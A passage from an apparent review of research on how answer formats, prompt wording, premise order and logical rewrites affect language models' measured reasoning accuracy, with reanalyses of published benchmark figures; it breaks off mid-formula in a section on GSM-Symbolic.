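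Extracting answers is often only a small problem on logic tests with short answers. *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?* (2026) compares reasoning and non-reasoning models on logical arguments, and most of the models almost always gave a clear verdict. For *LogicSkills*, Rabern and colleagues used GPT-4o to extract answers and found one clear extraction error and one doubtful case in a sample of 100 responses. Errors at that rate can't explain o3's lead of almost 89 points on countermodels.

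### Separating missing answers from wrong ones

Rabern and colleagues also ran an experiment in which missing answers greatly affected the results. They fine-tuned a small open model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, by continuing its training on new examples. One version was trained on 100,000 symbolization problems, another on 100,000 countermodel problems, and a third on both sets. In principle, both skills should also help a model judge validity. The table gives each version's accuracy, in per cent, on 300 problems of each type.

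| Training | Symbolization | Countermodels | Validity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.3 | 0.0 | 36.7 |
| Symbolization | 95.0 | 0.0 | 39.7 |
| Countermodels | 4.3 | 23.0 | 32.0 |
| Both | 95.7 | 22.7 | 21.3 |

After training on both skills, the model scored much lower on judging validity, largely because many of its responses no longer chose any of the six candidate conclusions. The share of responses that settled on an answer fell from 97.3% to 61.0%, while accuracy among those responses hardly changed, at 37.7% before training and 35.0% after it. Some of the other responses copied out the candidates with little comment, and others kept repeating numbered derivation steps. The training data had contained no validity questions, and the model had carried the layout of its training answers over to a task that needed a different one.

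A model's overall accuracy is the share of questions it answers multiplied by its accuracy on those questions:

Before training: 0.973 × 0.377 = 0.367

After training: 0.610 × 0.350 = 0.213

If only the answered share had changed, the result would have been

0.610 × 0.377 = 0.230

This is 13.7 points below the starting score, so the missing answers account for 89% of the 15.3-point drop. If the accuracy is changed first and the share second, their contribution is 12.7 points, or 83%. On either calculation, most of the drop is a format effect, provided the unanswered questions were no harder for the model than the rest.

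That condition may not hold. A derivation that keeps repeating itself could come from a misplaced layout habit, but it could also come from a model that has lost track of the reasoning. If the model could only have guessed on the 117 questions it left unanswered, with a one-in-six chance on each, forcing it to choose would have raised its score to about 28%, recovering less than half of the loss. A follow-up message asking only for the number of the chosen conclusion would help show which explanation is right. The small change in accuracy among answered questions is also uncertain, with a margin of error of about 9 points.

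After the training, the model became very good at symbolization and somewhat better at countermodels, but it was no more accurate on validity questions, even counting only the ones it answered.

The same arithmetic applies to a gain. Suppose that an older model gives a readable answer to 70% of questions and gets 80% of those right, while a reasoning model answers 98% and gets 85% of those right:

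Older model: 0.70 × 0.80 = 0.560

Reasoning model: 0.98 × 0.85 = 0.833

Of the 27.3-point gain, 22.4 points would come from raising the share of questions the older model answered to 98%, with no change in its accuracy, and the other 4.9 from better answers. The overall scores would be the same if both models had answered 98% of the questions and accuracy on the answered questions had risen from 57% to 85%. Readers can distinguish these cases only if researchers report the share of questions each model answered.

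### Formats that leave little room for working

The calculation misses cases where the format leads a model to a wrong answer that the extractor reads correctly. *Capacity, Not Format* (Fan, 2026) gives an example from competition mathematics. GPT-4o scored 56.3% when it could reason step by step, but 17.0% when the prompt asked for only the answer in JSON, a machine-readable layout made of named fields. Adding a field for reasoning raised the score to 58.7%, so the drop came from the lack of space for working rather than from JSON itself. The other three models in the experiment lost at most about 5 points under the answer-only instruction, so this weakness isn't universal. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) raises the same concern about very small models, which may have to write down partial results to keep track of them.

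The symbolization prompts in *LogicSkills* also didn't allow intermediate steps, but the validity and countermodel prompts allowed any number of them. A restriction on steps therefore can't explain why GPT-4o produced so few correct countermodels, although the model may not have written any steps out.

Fan's main experiment compared free step-by-step answers with answers in a much heavier JSON layout, which had nested fields for a restatement of the problem, a list of known values, a strategy, numbered steps with checks, and more. Fan also wrote a prompt that asked for the same content in ordinary prose, to separate the effect of the layout from that of longer instructions. The table shows how many points each model gained or lost with the heavy JSON layout, compared with free step-by-step answers.

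| Model | Logical deduction | Tracking swapped objects | Hard mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +2 | +1 | −0.6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −3 | −1 | −36.2 |
| GPT-4o | −5 | −1 | −12.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | −8 | −24 | −28.0 |

The logical deduction problems give clues about seven objects and ask which of several statements is true. Their results come from a single run of 100 problems, so chance could explain most of the differences in that column. Chance is less likely to explain the 24 points that GPT-4o-mini lost on tracking objects. On mathematics, where Fan averaged three runs, the losses were even larger for three of the four models.

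Sonnet and Haiku did almost equally well on the mathematics without a required format, at 89.3% and 88.7%, but on the problems that both solved, Sonnet's median response was 94 tokens and Haiku's was 665. Adding the JSON fields pushed 49 of Haiku's 100 responses past the limit of 2,048 tokens, and 45 of those were wrong. When Fan raised the limit to 8,192 tokens, Haiku's score in JSON rose from 52.5% to 84.0%, which removed 87% of the loss. Haiku also wrote much longer responses than Sonnet on logical deduction, but its median there was only 527 tokens, and it lost only 3 points.

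Truncation doesn't explain GPT-4o-mini's losses, because the model never reached the output limit on the mathematics problems and a higher limit hardly helped. Fan suggests that keeping track of fields, brackets and quotation marks competes with solving the problem, and that models with little spare capacity lose the most accuracy. In support of this, letting GPT-4o-mini reason freely before writing the JSON recovered 87% of the loss. Plain prose instructions of similar detail also lowered the two weaker models' scores much less than the JSON version did. Haiku, for example, scored 80.7% with the prose prompt.

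One result casts doubt on the contrast between Sonnet and Haiku. In a separate batch of runs, Sonnet scored 93% with the heavy JSON layout, but it scored only 60% and 63% when Fan repeated the test later. Its scores with the other layouts stayed stable. Fan attributes the drop to a change in how the provider served the model and keeps the original figure. That may be right, but if the later runs are more representative, the heavy layout lowers Sonnet's scores too. The evidence about truncation is firmer because it comes from changing a single setting for Haiku.

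### Habits triggered by the style of a prompt

A model may have ample space to write out its reasoning and still not use it. In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) studied this in Tülu 3, an open model whose training data is public. Some of that data consists of data-extraction tasks in a recognisable style, with phrases such as "You will be shown", headings such as "Context:", and requests for short answers such as "YES" or "NO".

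Murray and colleagues rewrote 1,500 logical reasoning questions from BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, in this style. They didn't change the logical content or ask for short answers. Tülu 3's responses still became 70% shorter on average, often just a single word, and its accuracy fell by 14%. Qwen2-7B, which was trained on different data, showed little change in length or accuracy between the same two sets of questions, so the rewriting had not made the questions themselves much harder. Tülu 3 had apparently learned to answer prompts in this style quickly, without working through the logic.

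The comparison with Qwen2-7B makes the training data a likely cause but doesn't prove it, since the two models differ in other ways. Murray and colleagues did test the cause of a different behavior directly. Tülu 3 tends to deny true statements about who invented what, and its training data includes about 250 examples that correct false ones. Training models with fewer of these corrections, or with more examples that affirmed true statements, weakened the tendency.

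Similar quirks occur in newer commercial models. Claude Haiku 4.5 answered "no" in all 20 attempts when asked "Is 2+5=7?", but never when asked "Is it the case that 2+5=7?" A test that used only the first wording would suggest that the model can't add small numbers.

Training on checked answers doesn't reliably remove such habits. In one part of Tülu 3's training data, many mathematics questions contain LaTeX, a notation for typesetting formulas, and many answers call a Python library. Tülu 3 has no access to that library, so it sometimes makes up the library's output. Adding LaTeX to ordinary mathematics questions made it call the library 50% more often and lowered its accuracy. The effect remained after the last stage of training, which rewarded correct answers to mathematics problems. The later stages of training strengthened some of several other habits and weakened others, but in general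 didn't eliminate any.

### Format sensitivity before and after reasoning models

Researchers already knew that format mattered before reasoning models appeared. *Unified Deployment-Aware Evaluation of Open Reasoning Language Models* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Sclar and colleagues, who found that changing a prompt's format without changing its meaning could greatly alter open models' scores. Their prompts contained a few solved examples, and they argued that a score from a single format could misrepresent a model. *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals* (2025) reviews more work of this kind. Also in 2024, Tam and colleagues required answers in JSON, XML or YAML, three machine-readable formats. According to Fan, they found significant losses in reasoning, with larger losses under stricter requirements. These studies show that format can affect results, but their figures describe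 an earlier generation of models and can't be carried over to models that reason at length before they answer.

In a more current test, *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) asked ten models to answer in JSON, XML, Markdown or LaTeX and compared the results with free-form answers. The tasks included ZebraLogic, a set of puzzles in which the solver uses clues to match people with attributes such as houses or pets. If a response broke the required format, the scorer still searched its text for the answer, so that a correct answer would not be marked wrong for its layout alone. The table shows the average change in accuracy on ZebraLogic, in percentage points, when a model had to use one of the four formats.

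| Model | Thinking off | Thinking on |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | −7 | +1 |
| Qwen3-8B | −11 | +1 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | +3 | −1 |
| OLMo 3 7B | −4 | −1 |
| SmolLM3 3B | −6 | −1 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | +1 | +8 |

With thinking on, no model lost more than a point. The models seem to do most of their reasoning before the format becomes relevant. They wrote similar amounts of hidden reasoning for a given question whatever the answer format, and at most about 3% of the sentences in that reasoning mentioned the format. Format explains less of the gains in the table than it might seem to. With thinking off, for example, OLMo 3.1 guessed quickly in 16% of its free-form answers, and requiring it to fill in a reasoning field prevented this.

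Lee and colleagues found that requesting a specific format lowered open models' scores by 3.9 points on average. Enforcing the format with software that blocks any token that would break its rules lowered them by a further 1.6 points. Lee and colleagues conclude that the request causes most of the loss, while Verma attributes most of it to the software. The main cause may differ between models. GPT-5.4 nano lost less than 3 points on mathematics when Lee and colleagues only requested XML, but 59 points when software enforced it, because the model filled the answer field with placeholder text.

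Three newer commercial models, including GPT-5.4 nano, lost little or no accuracy when the prompt simply asked for a format, even with thinking off. Fan suspects that such tests are too easy to expose the weakness. On difficult competition problems, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 96.2% in free form and 91.0% in JSON. With extended thinking on, the gap narrowed from 5.3 points to 2.3. Neither gap is statistically significant with 133 problems, so the results are only weak evidence that the strongest models remain sensitive to format.

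Ku (2026), in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, tested eight reasoning models on the Law School Admission Test, a multiple-choice exam used by American law schools. One prompt just asked the question, another gave detailed advice on method, and a third told the model to reply with only one letter. Over 1,037 questions, no model's score varied by more than 1.5 points between prompts. These models had done their reasoning before they wrote the letter. On a smaller set of 77 questions, one small model had seemed to improve from 53% to 70% under the letter-only prompt. The difference disappeared on the larger set, so format effects that appear in short tests may not be real.

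### Whether resistance to format effects is a gain in reasoning

Reasoning models are clearly less harmed by formats that leave no room for intermediate steps. Lee and colleagues switched thinking on and off in the same model, so the difference in their results can be attributed to the written reasoning itself. Training contributes by teaching the model to produce and use that reasoning.

There is less evidence that reasoning training protects against other format effects. The training makes models more likely to hit a length limit, and it may teach one layout without making the model more adaptable. The trained models in Lyu's study put their answers in the box the extractor required, but DeepSeek-R1 did no better than DeepSeek-V3 under ProofGrid's strict checker, even though it found more of the proofs.

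Whether reasoning models' added resistance to format requirements counts as better reasoning depends on how well older models do without those requirements. Lee and colleagues let the six open models answer freely, with thinking off, and then convert the answer to the required format in a second step. On ZebraLogic, all six did slightly better this way than in free form alone, so they could evidently solve the puzzles they had lost to the format. A reasoning model that avoids those losses is more useful to anyone whose software needs answers in a fixed layout, but avoiding them doesn't show that it can make deductions the older model couldn't.

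However, thinking seems to help with more than format. Ku switched it off in GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. Both parts of the exam ask for one letter out of five, so if thinking only helped models handle the answer format, both scores should have fallen about equally. Without thinking, Claude Opus 4 lost 3.9 points on logical reasoning and 0.2 on reading comprehension. GPT-5's losses were closer, at 3.8 and 2.7 points. Both models scored near the maximum with thinking on, which left little room for larger differences.

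## The same problem in different words and symbols

Some studies keep the answer format the same and change the problem's wording, for example by renaming its terms or replacing a premise with an equivalent one. The correct answer stays the same, so a model that follows the logic should give the same answer each time. If reasoning models' gains depend on familiar phrasing, they should shrink on the reworded problems.

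### Scoring the answers in pairs

The simplest test puts one problem in two equivalent ways and scores the two answers together. Jiang and Zhai did this in October 2026 with problems about people standing in a line, such as this one:

| Version | Premises | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Cara is in front of Dan. Amy is in front of Bob. Bob is in front of Cara. | Is Amy in front of Dan? |
| Rewritten | Bob is behind Amy. Cara is in front of Dan. Cara is behind Bob. | Is Amy in front of Dan? |

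Let R be the proportion of pairs in which both answers are right, D the proportion in which both are wrong, and U the proportion in which exactly one is right. Every pair belongs to one of these groups, so R + D + U = 1. A pair in the first group adds two right answers out of two to the model's total, a pair in the second adds none, and a pair in the third adds one out of two. The mean accuracy over both versions is therefore

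A = R + U/2

On yes/no questions, two wrong answers are also the same answer, so the model agrees with itself on R + D of the pairs.

GPT-5-mini answered 70.0% of the originals and 72.0% of the rewritten problems correctly, which makes it look almost indifferent to the wording. But R was 54.6%, D was 12.6% and U was 32.9%:

0.546 + 0.329/2 = 0.711

In 278 of the 1,800 pairs, the model got only the original right, and in 314 it got only the rewritten version right. These opposite results nearly cancelled out in the accuracy scores, which were 70% on the originals and 72% on the rewritten versions. With those scores, R, the share of pairs where the model was right both times, could be anywhere from 42% to 70%, so it has to be calculated from the paired answers.

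Some of this inconsistency would occur without rewording, because models usually generate text with some randomness and can answer the same prompt differently. To measure this, Jiang and Zhai sent each original prompt a second time. GPT-5-mini contradicted itself on 24.9% of these exact repeats, about three-quarters of the rate for reworded problems. The table shows the results for all six models in the main test, none of which wrote out any reasoning before answering.

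| Model | Accuracy, original (%) | Accuracy, rewritten (%) | Contradictions, same prompt twice (%) | Contradictions, reworded (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 94.1 | 87.1 | 6.3 | 14.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 93.1 | 89.8 | 3.6 | 12.1 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 81.4 | 72.9 | 22.0 | 27.9 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 75.9 | 71.4 | 16.4 | 27.5 |
| GPT-5-mini | 70.0 | 72.0 | 24.9 | 32.9 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 55.6 | 53.3 | 35.2 | 42.7 |

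Rewording raised every model's contradiction rate by 6 to 11 percentage points. The weaker models already contradicted themselves often without rewording, while rewording accounted for most of GPT-4.1's contradictions. The subtraction behind these figures gives only a rough estimate, since a model's answers may be more or less random on the reworded prompts than on the originals.

### Reordered premises, new phrases and invented words

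Jiang and Zhai's generator draws names from a pool of about 2,500, puts them in a random order and writes one comparison for each pair of neighbours. It then shuffles the comparisons and the list of names at the top of the prompt. Half the correct answers are "yes". The number of people, n, doubles at each step from 4 to 1,024, with 200 pairs of problems at each size.

An earlier version of the generator listed the names in the order of the line, which revealed the answer. Qwen3.5-27B scored 90.5% with that list and 77.3% with a shuffled one, so it had used the order as a clue without any training on these problems.

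The questions still allow a shortcut because they always concern the two people at the ends of the line, who each appear in only one premise. In the example, the only premise about Amy puts her in front of Bob, so she must be at the front, and the answer is "yes" whatever the other premises contain. A model can therefore answer a question about 1,024 people by finding one sentence. Success doesn't show that it followed a chain of 1,023 comparisons, and failure may mean only that it couldn't find that sentence in a long prompt.

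The full sample prompt printed in the paper contains a mistake. One premise says "Mark is behind Donna" when it should say "Donna is behind Mark", and the premises as printed don't determine the answer. The mistake is probably isolated, because GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 scored over 80% when every premise was reworded. If the generator regularly reworded premises without swapping the names, rewording all of them would reverse the whole line, and strong models would get nearly every answer wrong.

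The original and rewritten versions differ in both the order and the wording of the premises. Jiang and Zhai changed one at a time to separate the two effects. The table shows the accuracy of two models, in per cent.

| Change to the original problem | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 93.1 | 94.1 |
| Premises reshuffled | 93.2 | 93.6 |
| A quarter of premises reworded | 92.6 | 89.3 |
| Half reworded | 90.3 | 84.8 |
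| Three-quarters reworded | 90.5 | 86.1 |
| All reworded | 84.1 | 82.4 |
| All reworded and reshuffled | 84.1 | 82.9 |

Reshuffling made almost no difference to accuracy, while rewording every premise lowered it by about 9 points for GPT-4.1 and 12 for GPT-5. The question kept its original phrase throughout. In the last two rows, every premise uses "behind" and the question uses "in front of", so the model has to convert one into the other. GPT-4.1 did worse when all the premises used the same phrase than when they mixed the two, so mixing can't be its main difficulty.

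Negation could reduce consistency further. When the rewritten premises were phrased like "Amy is not behind Bob", Qwen3.5-27B gave matching answers on 60.2% of pairs, compared with 75.2% for ordinary rewording. GPT-5's rate fell only from 92.9% to 90.0%.

Changing the vocabulary of the whole problem had larger and less predictable effects. When "in front of" and "behind" became "to the left of" and "to the right of", GPT-4.1's accuracy on the original versions dropped from 93.1% to 70.9%, while Qwen3.5-27B's rose from 81.4% to 86.2%. The models' ranking reversed even though the underlying orders were identical, so a benchmark that used only one of these vocabularies would not rank them reliably. GPT-4.1 also became biased toward "yes", giving that answer to 78% of the original left/right questions when it was correct for only half.

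Jiang and Zhai tested the Qwen models with 31 vocabularies in all, including invented words. Qwen3.5-27B scored 87.1% with "more zorbic than" and "less zorbic than". With the invented directions "vorpward of" and "morpward of", its accuracy on the rewritten problems was 54.6%, close to guessing, even though the prompt explained that one was the reverse of the other. None of the models tested on these directions was much more consistent than chance.

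The most likely reason for the contrast is that "more" and "less" are ordinary English words, and their meanings show how the two phrases relate. With "vorpward" and "morpward", the model has to apply a rule it has just read. This may also be why nonsense words made so little difference in *LogicSkills*, where "all", "if" and the other logical words stayed in English.

A smaller experiment used rules closer to those in standard logic tests. Each rule appeared once as "If a and b, then c" and once as "c holds whenever a and b hold", with invented words in place of the letters. For all eight models, accuracy on the two versions differed by at most 2 points, but the models got exactly one version right in 18% to 32% of pairs. This experiment didn't repeat identical prompts, so some of that inconsistency may again be random. With 32 rules or more, scores on the original wording were mostly close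 to chance, and the problems were too hard for models answering immediately.

### The same model with more reasoning

The ordering study's most useful evidence on what reasoning adds is its test of GPT-5.4 at four levels of reasoning effort. At each level, the model received the same problems in the same two versions. The table shows the percentage of problems it answered correctly in each version and the percentage of pairs in which it gave the same answer to both versions.

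| Reasoning effort | Original, 4–1,024 people | Rewritten, 4–1,024 | Agreement, 4–1,024 | Original, 2,048 | Rewritten, 2,048 | Agreement, 2,048 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.1 | 82.6 | 79.2 | 67.0 | 67.5 | 60.5 |
| Low | 97.7 | 96.9 | 96.0 | 64.5 | 53.0 | 82.5 |
| Medium | 99.4 | 98.8 | 98.4 | 85.0 | 61.5 | 68.5 |
| High | 99.9 | 99.4 | 99.4 | 94.0 | 65.0 | 67.0 |

For problems with up to 1,024 people, reasoning nearly eliminated the effect of wording. With reasoning off, GPT-5.4 gave the same answer on 90.3% of exact repeats and 79.2% of reworded pairs, a gap of 11.1 points. At medium reasoning effort, the figures were 98.8% and 98.4%. Because the model was the same throughout, differences in training data can't explain the improvement. It wrote about 1,000 tokens of reasoning per original problem at low effort and about 2,000 at high effort. It generally wrote more for the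 rewritten versions, which suggests they took more work.

Performance appears to collapse in the results for 2,048 people. At high effort, the model got both versions right in 126 of the 200 pairs, only the original in 62, only the rewritten version in 4, and neither in 8. It did not run out of space, and it wrote more than 15,000 tokens of reasoning for a typical problem.

But the larger problems were also rewritten differently. Up to 1,024 people, the generator rewrote a block of comparisons at the back of the line. At 2,048, it rewrote each comparison independently with a 50% chance, so the two phrases were mixed irregularly along the whole line. Jiang and Zhai therefore don't attribute the failures to length alone. High-effort accuracy on the original versions was still 94.0%, so length seems to have lowered accuracy by about 6 points. The other 29 points between the original and rewritten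 versions must involve the wording, perhaps in combination with the length.

The endpoint shortcut makes this change of method more important. In the smaller problems, the single premise about the person at the front kept its original wording unless the generator had rewritten every premise. A model that looked up that premise would seldom have encountered rewording, whereas at 2,048 people the premise would have been reworded about half the time. The 99.4% agreement may therefore overstate how well high-effort reasoning handles mixed wording. With reasoning off, Jiang and Zhai also tried scattered rewriting on the smaller problems, and GPT-5.4's score on the rewritten versions fell from 82.6% to 74.9%. They don't report the same check with reasoning on.

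The low-effort results at 2,048 people also show that agreement alone is a poor measure. The model's two answers agreed in 165 pairs (82.5%), more than at any other level. Both answers were wrong in 65 of those pairs, as one would expect if the model gave nearly the same answer to everything.

With thinking on and a limit of 24,000 tokens, Qwen3.5-27B got 100.0% of the original problems and 99.6% of the rewritten ones right, counting only the responses it finished. Counting unfinished responses as wrong lowers these scores to 87.0% and 79.1%. The lower scores are the right ones for predicting what a user would get under that limit, but they are weak evidence that the model reasons badly about reworded problems.

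These results are evidence that a reasoning model's advantage on such problems does not depend on one phrasing, but "in front of" and "behind" are both common phrases. The invented directions would be a harder test, but the scores reported for them come from models with thinking turned off.

### Sensitivity to the order of premises

Before reasoning models became common, Chen and colleagues showed in 2024 that reordering premises could affect accuracy in both deduction and mathematics, according to *Order-Invariant Answers, Order-Sensitive Representations in Mathematical Reasoning* (Tao, 2026). The small effect of reshuffling on GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 doesn't contradict this, because Jiang and Zhai compared one random order with another. A model might still do better when each premise comes just before the one that depends on it.

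Tao asked whether a model that solves reordered problems also has to represent the different orders in the same way internally. One example gives four rules, F(3) = 7, G(7) = −2, F(5) = 9 and G(9) = 4, and asks for G(F(3)). The model has to go from 3 to 7 to −2 and ignore the other two rules. Tao presented 100 such problems in 50 different orders to 16 small models, with between 1 and 8 billion parameters, and recorded their internal activity before they began to answer. The measure was a ratio:

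SNR = (variation between the average patterns for different orders) / (variation between problems presented in the same order)

A high ratio means the model's internal activity clearly reflects the order of the rules. More accurate models tended to have higher ratios, although one might expect them to ignore the order and have low ones. The rank correlation between accuracy and the ratio was 0.86 in the easiest setting, 0.73 with more irrelevant rules, and 0.62 when the answer took three steps. After Tao controlled for model size, the three-step correlation fell to 0.47 and was no longer statistically significant.

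A model can evidently keep track of irrelevant features of how a problem is presented and still answer correctly. This qualifies the earlier finding that QwQ-32B's internal patterns for renamed actions became more alike as it reasoned. That convergence may help, but a model that lacks it isn't necessarily only matching surface patterns. Tao's results are correlations among small models. The accuracy scores are averages over all the orders, so they don't show how often a model solved the same problem in every order.

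### Rewriting arguments by logical laws

The ordering problems use one simple rule. In *LGMT*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) tested a much wider range of rewrites on arguments from three existing datasets, FOLIO, LogicNLI and ProverQA, which give each argument both in English and as formulas of first-order logic. The researchers changed a formula using a logical law, then had a language model translate the result back into English. For example, "All citizens of Lawton Park use the zip code 98199" became a statement that each person either isn't a citizen of Lawton Park or uses that zip code.

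The 20 kinds of rewrite fell into four groups: replacing a formula with an equivalent one, renaming people or properties, rearranging the premises, and changing the form of the conclusion. Zhou and colleagues sampled 3,091 of the 76,298 possible pairs of original and rewritten arguments and asked six models whether each conclusion was true, false or unknown given the premises.

The table shows the percentage of pairs in which a model's two answers contradicted each other and the percentage in which both matched the dataset's label. In the main test, the models were asked to reason step by step and were given no worked examples. The last two columns come from a version with worked examples.

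| Model | Contradictory answers | Both right | Contradictory, with examples | Both right, with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 20.8 | 61.0 | 17.2 | 69.9 |
| o4-mini | 22.1 | 56.2 | 21.8 | 67.6 |
| DeepSeek Chat | 24.7 | 55.7 | 26.0 | 58.9 |
| Llama 3.3 | 25.4 | 52.4 | 23.1 | 58.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 26.8 | 56.8 | 18.6 | 63.3 |
| DeepSeek Reasoner | 29.4 | 56.7 | 20.5 | 69.8 |

Zhou and colleagues classified o4-mini and DeepSeek Reasoner as reasoning models. One had the second-lowest contradiction rate in the main test and the other had the highest, so reasoning models had no consistent advantage. The researchers concluded that current models approximate logic by matching patterns.

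A model that gives the same wrong answer to both versions doesn't contradict itself, so contradiction rates alone make DeepSeek Reasoner look worse than it was. It gave the same wrong answer in 13.9% of pairs, compared with 19.6% for DeepSeek Chat. With worked examples, DeepSeek Reasoner and o4-mini both beat DeepSeek Chat and Llama 3.3 by about 9 percentage points or more in the share of pairs with both answers right. That looks like an advantage for reasoning, although Claude did equally well. The examples may have helped by clarifying what the test meant by "unknown".

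Wrong labels in the datasets can't by themselves produce a contradiction, because that measure compares a model's answers only with each other. But they can affect the share of pairs with both answers counted as right. In the main test, the models agreed with the labels on only 65% to 74% of the original arguments, which could reflect hard problems, bad labels or both. Zhou and colleagues had already removed some LogicNLI items with contradictory premises, as well as FOLIO items with unreadable formulas.

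A mismatch between an argument's English wording and its formulas is more serious, because the researchers made every rewrite from the formulas. Their main example of a failure has this mismatch. In the original argument, one premise is that a text-summarization model "is trained with machine learning algorithms", and the conclusion is that its training uses supervised learning. When the researchers replaced the properties with labels such as "Pre4", the tested model changed its answer from "true" to "unknown", which they counted as an error.

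Both answers are correct, because the two versions are not equivalent. The English premise implies that at least one algorithm trained the model. The formula means only that anything used to train the model is a machine-learning algorithm, which would be true even if nothing had been used. The rewritten conclusion is that at least one suitable algorithm exists. A situation in which nothing trained the model makes all the rewritten premises true and that conclusion false, so it is a countermodel.

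Zhou and colleagues audited 360 of the reported contradictions. GPT-5.4 screened them and flagged 54, which people then inspected. They confirmed four cases in which the translation had changed the meaning and one in which the software had misread an answer, a false-report rate of 1.4%. But the audit checked only whether each rewritten argument matched its new formula, not whether the original English matched the original formula, so the machine-learning example would have passed. The true rate of false reports is therefore unknown and could be much higher.

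Background knowledge causes a related problem. In another of the paper's examples, the premises are that Lawton Park is a neighbourhood in Seattle and that Tom is a citizen of Lawton Park, and the question is whether Tom is a citizen of Washington. The official answer is "unknown" because no premise connects Seattle with Washington. A model that used its knowledge of geography would answer "true". If a rewrite replaced "Washington" with a meaningless name, the same model would correctly answer "unknown". Its first answer would break the rule against outside knowledge, but the contradiction wouldn't show that it had trouble with logical form. Renaming produced contradictions in 33.1% of pairs across the six models, one of the highest rates in the study.

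Changes to the conclusion produced a similar rate, 33.8%, and some of these depend on outside knowledge in the opposite way. One adds a false statement with "or", as in "TikTok has chat features or video features, or five times five equals one". With basic arithmetic, a model can tell that the addition doesn't affect whether the conclusion is true. But the premises don't mention multiplication, so if the original conclusion was false, a model that relied strictly on the premises might reasonably call the new one unknown. DeepSeek Reasoner contradicted itself on 53% of these pairs.

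The lowest rate, 16.3%, came from changes to the premises, such as reordering or repeating them. These changes don't alter the meaning of any sentence, so they leave less room for such mismatches. For Claude, reordering produced contradictions in only 8.5% of pairs.

It is unclear how much of even that figure comes from wording, because Zhou and colleagues sent each prompt only once. They set the sampling temperature to zero to reduce randomness, but couldn't do so for the reasoning models, whose answers may therefore have changed more often for reasons unrelated to the rewrites. The paper also doesn't give the reasoning effort for any model, and it lists GPT-5.2, which can reason at length, as a conventional model. The study therefore provides good evidence that all six models sometimes changed their answers, but much weaker evidence about whether reasoning makes such changes less common.

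### Is "does it not follow" ambiguous?

*Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (Hasan, Greff and Grissom, 2026) reports some of the largest effects of wording. Probability operators are words such as "probably" and "might". In a typical item, Savir is probably going to be at a party, and the model must judge whether it is true that Savir might be there. The test's 14,320 prompts cover ten valid inference patterns and three invalid ones. The 29 models had to answer "yes" or "no", with thinking off or at its lowest setting wherever possible.

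Each inference appeared with several forms of question and with negated versions of them, which reversed the correct answer. The table gives the average accuracy across all the models.

| Question | Accuracy (%) | Negated question | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is it true that…? | 71.0 | Is it false that…? | 58.4 |
| Is it correct that…? | 69.9 | Is it incorrect that…? | 56.0 |
| Is it probable that…? | 71.4 | Is it not probable that…? | 56.5 |
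| Is it valid to conclude that…? | 67.6 | Is it invalid to conclude that…? | 48.8 |
| Does it follow that…? | 67.7 | Does it not follow that…? | 29.2 |

Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7 and the 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4 each scored at least 60 points lower on questions worded "Does it not follow that" than on the other negated questions. A score far below 50% on yes/no questions is strange, because a model that couldn't follow the logic should get about half right by guessing.

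The obvious explanation is that an English speaker who asks "Does it not follow that Savir might come?" usually thinks that it does follow and is inviting agreement, so "yes" means that it follows. The test's answer key is based on the literal wording, so "yes" means that it doesn't. Hasan and colleagues acknowledge this ambiguity and tested for its effect by comparing "incorrect" and "invalid" with "not correct" and "not valid".

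The reported scores can also be used to check whether a model read the "not" questions as invitations to agree. If it did, its answers should be about as accurate as usual once the answer key is reversed. For models that gave only "yes" or "no" answers, accuracy under the reversed key is 100% minus the reported score.

| Model | "Incorrect" or "invalid" (%) | "Not correct" or "not valid" (%) | Same answers, reversed key (%) |
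|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 78.5 | 17.5 | 82.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 78.1 | 20.8 | 79.2 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 77.6 | 13.7 | 86.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 66.6 | 26.3 | 73.7 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 91.5 | 37.2 | 62.8 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 72.3 | 42.6 | 57.4 |

For the first four models, reversing the answer key removes the whole deficit. They seem to have made the inference about as well as before but answered a question the researchers didn't intend. The last two models fit this explanation less well, and may have switched between readings. "Is it not probable that" also complicates the explanation, because it can invite agreement just as easily, yet the models did about as well on it as on "Is it incorrect that".

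These results mostly concern how models interpret a question before deriving an answer. Consistency still matters there, since a user who meant the question literally would get the wrong answer from Sonnet most of the time. Hasan and colleagues didn't test whether people would do better. They also ran the models with thinking off or at a minimum, so the results don't show whether more reasoning would help.

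Another comparison in the study was probably less equivalent than it looks. The statements "it is probable that Savir will be at the party" and "it is probable that Ashwin will be at the party" don't imply that both will probably be there. Sonnet rejected this inference 96.5% of the time. When the two statements were that Savir would probably attend an event and would probably give a presentation, it rejected the combined conclusion only 56.5% of the time. But if we assume the presentation is at the event, giving it involves attending, so the conclusion does follow. Simpler changes had much less effect. Switching between activities such as a party and a meeting moved the average model's accuracy by 3.4 points.

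### GSM-Symbolic and its re-evaluation

In the best-known test of this kind, GSM-Symbolic (2024), Mirzadeh and colleagues turned 100 school mathematics problems from GSM8K into templates and produced 50 versions of each with different names and numbers. The 25 models they tested generally scored lower on the new versions than on the originals. The researchers interpreted this as evidence that language models lacked genuine logical reasoning. Changing the numbers keeps the method of solution the same but changes the answer, so the test is not strictly answer-preserving.

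Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, reran the test on 20 of the models. Their main objection is that the 5,000 new problems come from only 100 templates and therefore aren't 5,000 independent pieces of evidence. They used a statistical model that gives each template its own level of difficulty:

log(p / (1 − p)) = a_template + b × v

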